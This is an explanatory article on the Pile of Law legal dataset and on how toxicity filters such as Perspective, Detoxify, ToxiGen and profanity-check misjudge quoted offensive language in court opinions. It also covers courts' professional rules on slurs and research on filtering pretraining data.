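# Lucia Zheng and the Pile of Law authors on filtering offensive language in legal text

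## What is the Pile of Law, and why does filtering its text raise a problem?

The Pile of Law is a collection of about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and administrative text, mostly from the United States, which seven researchers at Stanford University released in 2022. They meant it to train language models and to provide evidence in an argument about how developers clean training data. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022), in *Pile of Law*, give the example of a judge who quotes in full the name a plaintiff says her supervisor called her. A profanity filter flags the sentence, while a filter for intent to insult lets it pass because the judge is not insulting anyone.

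Court records contain many sentences with offensive language, because discrimination and harassment cases often depend on what somebody said, and judges commonly quote the words from the evidence. A developer who runs a profanity filter over legal text may therefore remove part of the record of how courts have dealt with abuse.

### Use, mention and the meaning of "toxic"

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that bananas have a peel uses the word "bananas", while someone who says that "bananas" has seven letters, or that Dan said "bananas", mentions it. These examples come from *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a later study of online replies that quote hateful posts to rebut them. Lucia Zheng, the third author of the Pile of Law paper, co-wrote the study. Under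 the definition it adopts, words are a mention when they refer to some property of the words themselves, such as their spelling or who said them. The judge's sentence is a mention because it attributes the name to the supervisor.

Gligorić and colleagues cite the Pile of Law for the point that people in legal settings have to quote harmful statements, as do journalists, teachers and people giving personal testimony. They also observe that online writers often leave out the quotation marks that would show they are mentioning a word rather than using it. Judges usually include them, which should make legal text one of the easier cases, but filtering with a plain word list ignores punctuation, so the marks make no difference.

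Whether a mention counts as toxic depends on what "toxic" means, and researchers disagree about that. Some of the papers that Henderson and colleagues review define it as disrespectful comments such as identity attacks, profanity and threats, with an emphasis on deliberate insult. Others include prejudice that a speaker expresses subtly or without noticing, as in the question "But where are you from, originally?" A third group counts any profanity, whatever the speaker intended. The judge's sentence is toxic if any profanity counts, but harmless if the standard is intent. The question about origins can express prejudice, but a word list would miss it because it contains no offensive word.

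These differences affect how researchers measure a filter's mistakes. A false positive is a harmless text that a filter marks as toxic, so one researcher will count the flag on the judge's sentence as a false positive and another will count it as correct.

### How developers filter pretraining data

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Common Pile v0.1* that the model learns the structure of language and gains broad knowledge this way. The text, called pretraining data, now runs to trillions of tokens, far more than any team could read, so developers who want to keep offensive material out of it rely on a toxicity filter.

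The simplest filter is a word list, which removes any page containing a listed word. The other common kind is a classifier, a small model trained on examples labelled toxic or harmless. It scores each text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic, and the developer chooses a threshold above which text is treated as toxic. A lower threshold catches more abuse, but also more quotations of abuse.

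For example, *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing data for later tuning, by default accepts a text whose highest score is below 0.1 and rejects one that scores above 0.5. It can send anything in between to a language model for another check. The documentation recommends raising the lower threshold to 0.2 for clinical, legal and social-science material. This avoids extra checks on harmless text, but the upper threshold doesn't change, so the toolkit still rejects a quotation scoring above 0.5 without another check.

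In 2022 Henderson and colleagues surveyed what the makers of five well-known models and datasets had done about toxic content:

- Google's researchers used a word list for C4, a corpus of cleaned web pages.
- DeepMind relied on Google SafeSearch, a filter for explicit search results, when it assembled the data for its model Gopher.
- The makers of The Pile, an open corpus of about 800GB, left out whole sources that they considered too explicit or racist.
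- OpenAI applied no toxicity filter to the data for GPT-3, although it did use a classifier to select pages that resembled curated, high-quality text.
- CCNet, a pipeline for extracting text from web crawls, had no toxicity filter either.

Henderson and colleagues called such filtering ad hoc and complained that it ignored context. A word list flags a word regardless of who says it, and dropping a source discards its harmless documents along with the harmful ones.

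Classifiers have become common since that survey, but the problem with court text remains. In June 2025, Kandpal and colleagues released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, including American court decisions. They ran two toxicity classifiers over the decisions, with a threshold of 0.1. The classifiers came from the toolkit for another open corpus, *Dolma* (2024), and had been trained on forum comments with labels such as "threat", "insult" and "obscene". Classifiers trained on forum comments therefore helped determine which court decisions would be used to train a model. The team did not apply them to British parliamentary debates or US government publications.

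Filtering probably had a modest effect on the court decisions. It reduced them from 6.92 million documents to 6.74 million, a loss of about 2.7%. That loss includes documents that fell below a minimum length, so it is unknown how many the toxicity classifiers removed, or how many of the lost documents merely quoted something offensive.

Other developers have made different choices. *Apertus* (2025), which presents an open multilingual model, dropped the 5% of web documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores. This rule removes the same share of each language's documents regardless of how toxic they are. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) moved high-scoring documents in its Portuguese corpus into a separate subset and kept them for research, which at least lets false positives be recovered.

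### What the dataset contains

The Pile of Law contains roughly 10 million documents and 30 billion words from 35 sources. More than half of it by size comes from CourtListener, a free archive of American court records. This portion includes about 79GB of judicial opinions and about 70GB of docket entries and filings, including lawyers' briefs. Contracts make up about 56GB more, and decisions of the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits, make up about 18GB. The rest includes statutes, regulations, congressional hearings, letters of the American founders and study outlines for the bar exam.

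Some sources come from outside the United States, including two Canadian appeal courts, the European Court of Human Rights, the European Parliament and the world's constitutions. The authors wanted to include more non-American sources, but licences prevented this. For instance, the main online archive of British and Irish judgments forbids users to store its texts. The authors add that their expertise is in American law, so the dataset can mainly show American legal norms.

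Offensive words appear in these sources for different reasons. In modern opinions, they appear mostly in quotations. Some state codes still contain archaic laws in which the legislature itself used words that readers would now call toxic. Transcripts of congressional hearings record politicians, who are not bound by the professional rules for judges and lawyers. Henderson and colleagues concede that they could not measure how much implicit bias or stereotyping the text contains, so their argument that the collection is mostly free of direct abuse applies only to explicit epithets.

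### The authors and Zheng's part

Peter Henderson and Mark Krass, who both combined a law degree with a doctorate, led the work and contributed equally. The other authors are Zheng, Neel Guha, Christopher Manning, Dan Jurafsky and Daniel Ho, who directs Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab). The team started from courts' long experience in deciding what to disclose, and Krass told Stanford Law School that they had asked themselves, "why not import those standards into the machine learning environment?" No published source separates Zheng's contribution to the argument about toxicity from her colleagues' contributions, so it is safest to credit all seven.

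Her earlier work bears more directly on the dataset's other purpose, training legal models. Zheng was the first author of *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021), with Guha, Brandon Anderson, Henderson and Ho. Legal language looks unlike ordinary English, yet researchers had found few large gains from pretraining models on it. They suspected that the existing tests were too easy, so they built a harder one called CaseHOLD. It has more than 53,000 multiple-choice questions, and each requires picking the holding (the point of law a court decided) of a cited case. On this test, a model pretrained on legal text with its own legal vocabulary beat BERT, a standard general model, by 7.2 points of F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

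The Pile of Law team later tested its own model on CaseHOLD. The model scored 75.0, against 71.3 for a general model of the same size and 78.5 for a smaller model trained only on case law. Training on the wider collection helped, but less than training on a narrow one closely matched to the task. The team suspected that it had not trained its model for long enough.

Zheng earned her bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford in 2022, according to Stanford RegLab's *Lucia Zheng* page. She is now studying there for a joint law degree (JD) and computer science doctorate, advised by Ho, Manning and Henderson. She studies how language models reason when information is incomplete and there are competing interpretations.

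### An unfiltered collection and four filters

The authors did not filter the collection as a whole for toxicity. They argued that a legal model has to understand civil rights cases such as *Brown v. Board of Education*, which ended official school segregation, even though such opinions refer to unjust laws. They also wanted other researchers to be able to study how toxicity filters fail on the text, and filtering it first would have removed the passages needed for that.

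They made an exception for posts from two Reddit forums about legal advice, included because they discuss law in plain English. They kept only posts with at least one well-rated answer and removed every post that a program called profanity-check flagged as profane. Their stated reason for filtering heavily was the risk of teaching a model incorrect legal advice, which has little to do with swearing. The forum posts make up only about 0.4GB, so filtering them hardly alters the collection, but it fits poorly with the argument. A worker who quotes her supervisor's insult when asking a forum what to do about it is in much the same position as the judge, and profanity-check may well have removed her post.

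The same program is one of four filters that the authors compared on opinions of the US Supreme Court, where the filters often disagreed.

- **profanity-check** is a small open-source classifier by Victor Zhou, who trained it on text that people had labelled as clean or profane.
- **Perspective** is an online service from Google's Counter Abuse Technology team and Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online discussion. Its makers trained it on internet comments that people had rated.
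- **Detoxify**, by Laura Hanu and the company Unitary, is an open-source set of models trained on comment data that Jigsaw had released for public competitions. It scores six kinds of toxicity separately.
- **ToxiGen** targets prejudice that a writer conveys without slurs. For *ToxiGen* (2022), researchers had a language model produce over 274,000 sentences about 13 minority groups, balanced between toxic and benign, and used them to improve existing hate-speech classifiers.

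Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of Perspective, which Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bye Bye Perspective API* as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. After that date, nobody outside Google will be able to rerun the part of the comparison that uses Perspective.

None of the four filters was designed for legal text. Filters can be built for a particular kind of writing. *Common Corpus* (2025), for example, presents Celadon, a classifier for old public-domain documents with archaic wording and scanning errors, and warns that it may not work on web pages without adaptation. The same caution applies to the four filters, which were designed for comments and short statements but which the Pile of Law study ran on judicial opinions dating back to the nineteenth century.

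## What happened when toxicity filters were run on Supreme Court opinions?

Henderson and colleagues split US Supreme Court opinions into sentences, scored them with profanity-check, Perspective, Detoxify and ToxiGen, and compared the results. They dated the opinions with records from Harvard's Caselaw Access Project, a digitised collection of American case law. They also sorted the cases by subject, which let them look at civil rights cases separately.

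### Scores for three decisions about race

To illustrate how far the filters disagree, the authors printed the scores for one sentence from each of three decisions.

| Decision | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

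The dispute in *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) began with a fair housing ordinance in Akron, Ohio, which set up a commission to act against housing discrimination. Voters then amended the city charter so that no such ordinance could take effect until a majority of the city's voters had approved it. The Ohio courts held that the amendment made the ordinance ineffective and did not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment, reasoning that the amendment treated everyone alike on paper but in practice burdened the minorities who needed the ordinance. The scored sentence, "The majority needs no protection against discrimination," is part of this reasoning.

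That sentence contains no insult, prejudice or profanity, so ToxiGen's score of 0.81 is a false positive under every definition of toxicity that the authors reviewed. The authors do not explain the score, but ToxiGen is designed to detect prejudice expressed without slurs and may have flagged the sentence because it is a blunt general statement about groups and discrimination.

*Loving v. Virginia* concerned a white man and a Black woman who married in Washington and returned home to Virginia, where a court convicted them under the state's ban on interracial marriage. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the ban. The scored sentence comes from the Virginia statute, which made such a marriage a felony punishable by imprisonment. The justices quoted the statute to strike it down, so the sentence is a mention rather than a use. All four filters scored it above 0.5, but only ToxiGen scored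 it far above that.

Dred Scott was an enslaved man whose owner, an army surgeon, had taken him to live in Illinois and then at Fort Snelling, in a territory where Congress had prohibited slavery. He sued for his freedom. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that a Black man whose ancestors had come to the country as slaves could not be a citizen and therefore could not sue in federal court. It also held that Congress had no power to keep slavery out of the territory. The scored sentence states the holding on citizenship as law, so it is a use, yet no filter scored it above 0.54. The authors suggest that its archaic language may be the reason. The sentence also contains no insult of the kind commenters post online.

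### Would a filter delete *Hunter* and *Loving* but keep *Dred Scott*?

The authors concluded from these scores that a filter working on whole documents could easily delete *Hunter* and *Loving* while leaving *Dred Scott* in the data. To test this with the printed scores, we can assume that a developer drops any document with a sentence scoring above a threshold, and that each decision consists only of its scored sentence. The claim then holds if some threshold is lower than the scores for *Hunter* and *Loving* but at least as high as the score for *Dred Scott*.

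With ToxiGen, any threshold between 0.54 and 0.81 removes *Hunter* but keeps *Dred Scott*. No threshold does this with the other three filters, because each gave *Hunter* a lower score than *Dred Scott*. None of the three scored *Hunter* above 0.05, so they would keep it at any usual threshold.

The claim is stronger for *Loving* alone, which every filter scored above *Dred Scott*. At a threshold of 0.5, profanity-check and Detoxify would both delete *Loving*, which ended bans on interracial marriage, and keep *Dred Scott*, which denied Black Americans citizenship. Perspective would do so only at thresholds between 0.50 and 0.54.

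At a threshold of 0.7, ToxiGen would remove *Hunter* and *Loving*, while the other three filters would keep all three decisions. Hartmann and colleagues give 0.7 as an example of the ad hoc thresholds that researchers have used with Perspective, often without reporting them. Kandpal and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1 for the Common Pile, though with different classifiers. At that threshold, all four filters would remove *Loving* and *Dred Scott*.

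A full decision has hundreds of sentences, and some in *Dred Scott* are harsher than the one the authors scored. Their sentence is the fourth point in the numbered summary that precedes Chief Justice Roger Taney's opinion in the official report. The sixth point describes Black people as persons whom the Constitution treated as "morally lawful to deal in as articles of property". A developer who judged each document by its worst sentence would therefore be more likely to remove *Dred Scott* than one who scored only the authors' sentence. A developer who used the average score might keep all three decisions, since much of any opinion deals with procedure and precedent. The authors report no score for any whole decision, so their claim about deleting documents rests on single sentences. Because they also chose those sentences by hand, the table doesn't show how often a filter scores a harmless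 sentence above a racist one.

### How often did the filters agree?

For a broader comparison, the authors measured agreement across all the sentences with Cohen's kappa. Simple percentages would be misleading here. If filters flag very few sentences, any two of them will agree on nearly everything just by passing the same harmless text. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

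kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In an invented example, filter A flags 20 of 1,000 sentences, filter B flags 30, and 5 of these are flagged by both. Both filters pass 955 sentences, so they agree on 960, or 96%. By chance, they would both flag 0.06% of sentences (2% of 3%) and both pass 95.06% (98% of 97%), for a chance agreement of 95.12%. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.9512) / (1 − 0.9512), or about 0.18. The filters agree on 96% of all sentences but on only 5 of the 45 that at least one of them flags.

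The authors grouped the sentences by decade and used kappa to measure agreement between profanity-check and Perspective. Agreement was very low, although it rose over time. They took this as a sign that the filters struggle with language far removed in time from their training data. An appendix compares every pair of filters. The authors note that Detoxify and Perspective may agree more than other pairs because their training data appear to come from similar sources. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

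Modern language may not be the only cause of the rise, because kappa also depends on how common toxic sentences are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two filters each catch 80% of toxic sentences and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If 1% of the sentences are toxic, kappa is about 0.22. If 10% are toxic, it is about 0.62, although neither filter has improved. The filters flagged many more sentences in the civil rights cases of the mid-twentieth century, so part of the rise in kappa could come from this change in the mix of sentences. Comparing samples with the same share of flagged sentences from each decade would help separate the two explanations.

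### Civil rights cases from 1950 to 1970

The authors also tracked the share of sentences that each filter scored above 0.5. In civil rights cases, some filters showed this share rising sharply between 1950 and 1970, when official segregation ended. The authors think that many of these opinions quoted or described racist laws before striking them down, as *Loving* did. Other filters did not show the rise, which the authors attribute to differences in how the filters define toxicity.

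In an appendix, the authors used another measure, the 97.5th percentile of toxicity scores, to find a "highly toxic" sentence in each opinion since 1875. In an opinion of 400 sentences, this is the sentence with the eleventh-highest score. They didn't use the highest score because it can vary widely between opinions by chance. They then averaged these scores by year, separately for civil rights cases and all other cases. On this measure, toxicity scores began to rise in the late 1940s, even though many of the cases with high-scoring sentences helped to dismantle segregation.

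*Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, scored 0.535 on this measure with Perspective, meaning that about one sentence in forty in the opinion scored at least that high. Filtering out every document with a sentence above 0.5 would remove *Brown*. It is unclear whether a threshold of 0.7 would also remove it, because the measure excludes the highest scores.

A score of 0.535 does not mean the sentence has a 53.5% chance of being toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the makers of Perspective adjusted its scores against comments that were half toxic and half harmless, and toxic sentences are surely much rarer in court opinions. Suppose one sentence in 100 were toxic and the scores otherwise behaved as they would on the balanced set. A score of 0.535 corresponds to odds of 1.15 to 1 on that set. Multiplying by the odds of 1 to 99 in the opinions gives odds of about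 0.012, or a chance of roughly 1%. The one-in-100 figure is invented, but the calculation shows why it is risky to treat scores above 0.5 as probabilities above one half, as the authors did in this analysis.

The authors did not count how many of the flagged sentences were quotations, so their explanation for the rise is a plausible guess. Judges of the period also used terms such as "Negro" and "colored", which were then standard, when writing about race in their own words. Filters can flag a sentence just because it names a group. Hartmann and colleagues note that in early tests by Perspective's makers, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. If racial terms caused much of the rise, a filter that recognised quotations would still flag many harmless sentences in these opinions.

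### What happened when the surrounding text was added?

In another experiment, the authors took the 5,000 sentences that ToxiGen had rated most toxic and rescored each one together with the two sentences before it and the two after it, or fewer at the start or end of a document. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score fell by 55 to 57 points (95% confidence interval). A drop of that size would take a score of 95 to about 39, below many filtering thresholds.

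Some of the drops in score corrected an error. One of the seven passages the authors printed, from *Loving*, explains that Virginia had convicted the couple under its laws against interracial marriage, then quotes the section about leaving the state to marry. Its score fell from 0.82 to 0.40, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would now keep it. The score for another passage, in which a judge describes protesters' signs bearing anti-gay slurs, fell from 0.99 to 0.01.

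However, scores also fell when the judge was speaking for himself. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which upheld segregated railway cars. In arguing against segregation, he described the Chinese as "a race so different from our own" that the United States refused them citizenship, then complained that a Chinese passenger could ride in a coach closed to Black citizens. The surrounding sentences continue the comparison without condemning it. Yet the score fell from 0.78 to 0.03, which would let the passage through any filter with a usual threshold.

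The seven examples do not show ToxiGen's scores falling further for mentions than for uses, as they should have if the model had used the added sentences to recognise quotations. The three passages that the authors labelled as uses ended at 0.07 or below. Two of the three mentions ended at 0.01 or below, but the *Loving* passage, where the text clearly introduces the quotation, ended at 0.40. The remaining passage, which the authors labelled ambiguous, discusses public aid to religious schools and contains nothing offensive, and its score fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Seven passages are too few to be conclusive, particularly as the authors chose two of them by hand, but they suggest that the added text mostly diluted whatever had raised the scores.

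The authors' choice of sentences also exaggerates the effect. A score near 1 has almost no room to rise, so nearly any change to the text will lower it, whatever the neighbouring sentences say. A fairer test would have included sentences with middling and low scores. It could also have added unrelated sentences from other opinions, to separate the effect of length from the effect of meaning. The authors report this test only for ToxiGen, which was trained on short statements, so it is unclear how far the other three filters would respond in the same way.

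Even so, a fall of more than half the scale is a serious problem for anyone filtering long documents. Developers who score each sentence separately will flag many quotations, but they may miss open racism if they score longer passages instead. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation omits. One sentence in the Harlan passage is more than 600 characters long, so it would exceed that limit even on its own.

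### Missing labels and scores that nobody can reproduce

Apart from the seven printed passages, the authors did not have people label the sentences as uses or mentions. The experiments therefore cannot show what share of the flagged sentences were false positives, or how much real abuse the filters missed. Kappa does not show this either, because it measures only agreement between filters, and two filters can make the same mistake.

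The paper presents these experiments under the heading of calibration, but measuring calibration also requires labels. For example, a researcher would check whether people judged about 70% of the sentences with scores around 0.7 to be toxic. The answer would depend on whether they counted all profanity as toxic or only deliberate insults. According to Detoxify's documentation, the model tends to score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Labeling even a few hundred flagged sentences under both definitions would have shown how much of the problem came from quotation. Later studies have used such labels to test filters on quoted speech.

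The Perspective part of the work is already difficult to repeat. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February 2026, so only existing users can run the service before it closes on December 31. Even they may get different scores from those the authors got in 2022, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers, which leaves researchers no way to return to an earlier one. Hartmann and colleagues describe the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings used to test whether language models produce toxic continuations. When researchers scored it again with a later version of Perspective, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, with about 10,000 going from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 going the other way.

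Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 toxicity datasets and benchmarks. The archive records how the service behaved in its last year, but researchers cannot use it to recover the version that scored *Brown* at 0.535. They can still run profanity-check and Detoxify on the same opinions, since both are open source.

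## What do courts' rules on offensive words imply for a filter?

The filters in the Supreme Court experiment disagreed partly because their makers had different ideas of what counts as toxic. Henderson and colleagues suggest taking a standard from the legal profession, which has its own rules about offensive language. Their argument has four steps:

1. Professional rules in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom forbid judges and lawyers to use overtly biased language, and the United Nations has put forward similar norms.
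2. In an adversarial legal system, each side has a reason to complain if the other breaks these rules in writing.
3. Slurs in modern legal text are therefore mostly quotations or other mentions, and most of the rest come from historical material.
4. A filter that follows the courts should remove slurs that a writer intends as insults and keep slurs that a writer quotes.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about how judges and lawyers behave, but step 4 is advice to developers, which could be wrong even if those claims are all true.

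### What the professional rules forbid

The American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which states can adopt, forbids judges to show bias or prejudice through words or conduct in their official duties, and the official comment gives epithets and slurs as examples. Judges must also hold lawyers in their courtrooms to this standard. Judges and lawyers may still refer to race, sex and similar characteristics when these are relevant to the case. The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct, an international code on which the UN published a commentary in 2007, likewise forbid judges to show bias towards a person or group on irrelevant grounds. This test of relevance is similar to the distinction between using and mentioning a word, but not identical, since a judge could quote a slur for no good reason.

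The justices of the US Supreme Court had no formal code of conduct when the Pile of Law appeared. The code they adopted in November 2023 tells them to avoid prejudiced or biased behavior but provides no means of enforcement. The argument relies partly on the threat of discipline, which was therefore especially weak at the court whose opinions the experiment used.

The rules for lawyers are also in dispute. In 2016 the ABA added Model Rule 8.4(g), which makes it misconduct for lawyers to engage in harassment or discrimination in connection with their work. Many states have declined to adopt it, and critics argue that it punishes speech protected by the First Amendment. Zachary Greenberg, a lawyer who gave talks about free speech, challenged Pennsylvania's version because he feared that quoting slurs in them would bring a complaint. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that he could not sue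 because he faced no credible threat of discipline, so it did not decide whether the rule was constitutional. Papandrea (2024) examines the similar question of when the First Amendment allows schools to regulate law students' "unprofessional" speech.

### Should lawyers quote slurs in full?

The best evidence that judges quote offensive words comes from *Quoting Epithets in the Classroom and Beyond* (2020), by the law professors Randall Kennedy of Harvard and Eugene Volokh, then at UCLA. They searched the legal database Westlaw for the best-known slur against Black people and found it in more than 9,500 opinions and orders since 2000 and in nearly 5,000 earlier ones. The judges who have quoted it include Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Clarence Thomas and Sonia Sotomayor. Newspapers are far more cautious. One common profanity appeared in more than 10,000 opinions, but it had never appeared in the print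 editions of 38 of the 48 major American newspapers in another database, and had appeared only 16 times in the other ten.

A word list would flag all of these opinions. But the counts don't show what share of the hits are quotations, because a search for a word returns every document that contains it.

Judges rarely explain why they quote slurs in full. *The New Taboo*, an excerpt on Volokh's blog from the 2021 published version of his article with Kennedy, gives two examples of courts that did. Colorado's Supreme Court wrote in 2020 that it reproduced a slur "to give an uncensored account of the facts". In 2015 Rhode Island's Supreme Court printed a defendant's alleged epithets because his exact words were central to the appeal. Kennedy and Volokh infer that judges treat accuracy as part of doing justice. They think law teachers should be free to quote the same material, because students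 will have to handle it in practice and a euphemism hides some of its ugliness.

Henderson and colleagues cite the Stanford law professor Richard Thompson Ford's *Racial Epithets and Racial Etiquette* (2021) for the opposing view. Ford had already objected in 2020, after his colleague Michael McConnell, in a class on the Constitution, read out a line attributed to the American founder Patrick Henry that contained the slur. Above the Law, a legal news site, quoted Ford at the time as saying that the distinction between use and mention was irrelevant. Many students had said that they experienced the word as an insult and an assault, and had asked their teachers not to say it. He thought it presumptuous to assume that they were being oversensitive. Kennedy disagreed in a letter about the same lecture, writing that he would not defer to demands for silence or avoidance. Volokh posted the letter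 on The Volokh Conspiracy as *Prof. Randall Kennedy (Harvard Law) on Accurately Quoting Racial Epithets*.

In *The Etiquette of Equality*, Eidelson (2023) explains how a listener's reaction can matter even when the speaker meant no insult. Wearing bright clothes to a typical American funeral insults the family only because dark clothes are the conventional sign of respect. Conventions about words work similarly. "Homosexual" was once neutral, but many people now hear contempt when a speaker chooses it over "gay". Eidelson also sees drawbacks in such conventions, including that they discourage people from expressing ideas that others could misunderstand.

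Ford's objection is about people who have to listen. Pretraining data has no such audience, so the objection applies mainly to what a model writes for its users. Henderson and colleagues also discuss the dispute in relation to output. They think court practice suggests that models should sometimes portray toxic behavior explicitly, for accuracy or to persuade a reader, but they acknowledge that this is contested. A developer could agree with Ford about output and still keep quoted slurs in the training data. Eidelson's example is more of a problem for filtering, because a judge in 1975 could have written "homosexual" with no hostile intent, and a filter based on present conventions would flag it.

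### Rules about speakers and rules about records

A professional rule is for deciding who deserves punishment, not which text a filter should keep. The Volokh Conspiracy excerpt describes a Kansas case, *In the Matter of Cullins*, in which the state's Supreme Court suspended a trial judge for using vulgarities and epithets, and quoted three of the words a total of 62 times in doing so. Kennedy and Volokh take this as proof that courts separate use from mention. It also shows that a court can punish a speaker severely while preserving what he said. A developer who treated text as the Kansas court did would have little reason to delete anything.

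The parallel argument about privacy in "Pile of Law" doesn't have this weakness. US federal courts keep birth dates, account numbers and minors' names out of public filings. These rules apply to documents, so a developer could apply them directly to a corpus. For offensive language, the closest equivalent may be Rule 12(f) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge strike "scandalous" matter from a pleading. Judges generally leave offensive material in place when it bears on the dispute. That practice would be a stronger reason to keep quoted slurs than the rules on professional conduct.

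A filter that followed courts' rules would also handle cases that the distinction between use and mention gets wrong. Suppose a plaintiff attaches her supervisor's racist email to her complaint. The email uses a slur as an insult, without quotation marks, so a filter that examined only the email would remove the slur. The court keeps it because it is evidence. To reach the same result, the filter would need information about who filed the document and why.

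Much offensive language also falls outside the professional rules. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that legal norms permit speech affected by implicit bias, and that some lawyers feel obliged to use stereotypes when this may help a client, for example in asylum cases or when defending someone accused of sexual assault. The ABA's comment lists negative stereotyping alongside slurs, so its code for judges, as written, is stricter than this account suggests. But the code doesn't bind legislators, whose speeches are in the Pile of Law, or people who file court papers without a lawyer, and it didn't exist for the judges of earlier centuries.

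The sentence from *Dred Scott* that the authors scored denies citizenship to Black Americans but contains no slur of the kind that the professional rules target. A filter based on those rules would keep it, as the existing filters would at many thresholds. The rule-based filter would also keep *Loving*, where the offensive passage is a quotation, but it could not identify *Dred Scott* as the more racist text. This matters less for a legal model, which the authors think has to understand cases about unjust laws. If *Dred Scott* belongs in the training data, filters are right to keep it, and the only valid complaint is that existing filters delete *Loving*.

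Pile of Law anticipates some of these objections. It says that legal rules are neither "optimal nor monolithic", but defends them because judges, legislators and policymakers worked them out under public scrutiny. That is a good reason to prefer them to one engineer's private word list. However, those people were deciding how professionals should behave and weren't considering what a language model should learn from.

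### The authors' advice to developers

Henderson and colleagues treat the courts' rules as a minimum, so developers should remove at least the slurs that writers intend as insults. But a developer who deleted every opinion containing a slur would also meet that minimum, so it gives no reason to keep anything. The case for keeping quotations has to come from the courts' preference for complete records, which the authors discuss mostly in connection with privacy.

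They also warn that word lists remove too much. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, found the same problem outside the law. They ran two word lists and two classifiers over web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The rate for the whole web may differ, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. The students also agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.46).

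One of the word lists, the list of sexual terms used to filter Google's C4 corpus, flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, counting only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. In a legal corpus, such a list could do particular damage to discrimination cases, where the dispute is often about the parties' identities.

The authors would sometimes filter more strictly than the courts do, depending on the model's context window. They give the example of RoBERTa, which takes in at most 512 tokens. If a quoted tirade fills most of that space, they argue, the model learns the words as if somebody were using them directly. The risk is greatest when the sentence introducing the quotation falls outside the window, because nothing then marks the words as somebody else's.

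Developers often cut training text into chunks of equal length, and longer chunks are less likely to split a quotation and its introduction. If the two together take up 100 tokens and start at a random point, the probability that a cut falls somewhere inside them is 99/512, or about 19%, with 512-token chunks and about 5% with 2,048-token chunks.

Context windows have grown since 2022. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens, about 2,000 times RoBERTa's limit. The authors expected longer windows to make it more reasonable to adopt judicial norms, so this growth has largely removed that reason for extra caution. But training chunks can still be much shorter than the longest input a finished model accepts, and some research models still train on short ones. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a study of ways to make models less toxic, used chunks of 2,048 tokens.

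A longer window doesn't help in every case. RoBERTa learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, but most current language models predict each token only from the tokens before it. When such a model learns to predict a quoted slur, it can use the preceding words, such as "the plaintiff testified that her supervisor called her". It can't use a condemnation in the next paragraph, though it does learn that condemnation tends to follow.

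### Does removing toxic text improve a model?

The argument from legal rules assumes that removing intended slurs does some good. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of filtering by training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and The Pile that differed in age, sources, quality and toxicity. To filter for toxicity, they removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 to 0.3. Models trained on the filtered text produced less toxic output but did worse on standard tasks such as answering questions.

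One possible reason is that toxic documents were, on average, better written than non-toxic ones. Books were the most toxic source and contained high-quality text. The reduction in toxic output is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers used Perspective both to filter the data and to grade the models. If Perspective wrongly flagged a quotation in the training data, it would also count similar text from a model as toxic.

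Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether training a model on toxic text would make it easier to correct afterwards. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Any differences between the versions therefore came from the added posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts.

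| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Preference training teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Steering changes the model's internal activations as it generates text, pushing them away from a direction associated with toxicity. The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment in the table. Strong steering also damaged its general ability to predict text more than it damaged the clean model's, though weak steering did little such damage.

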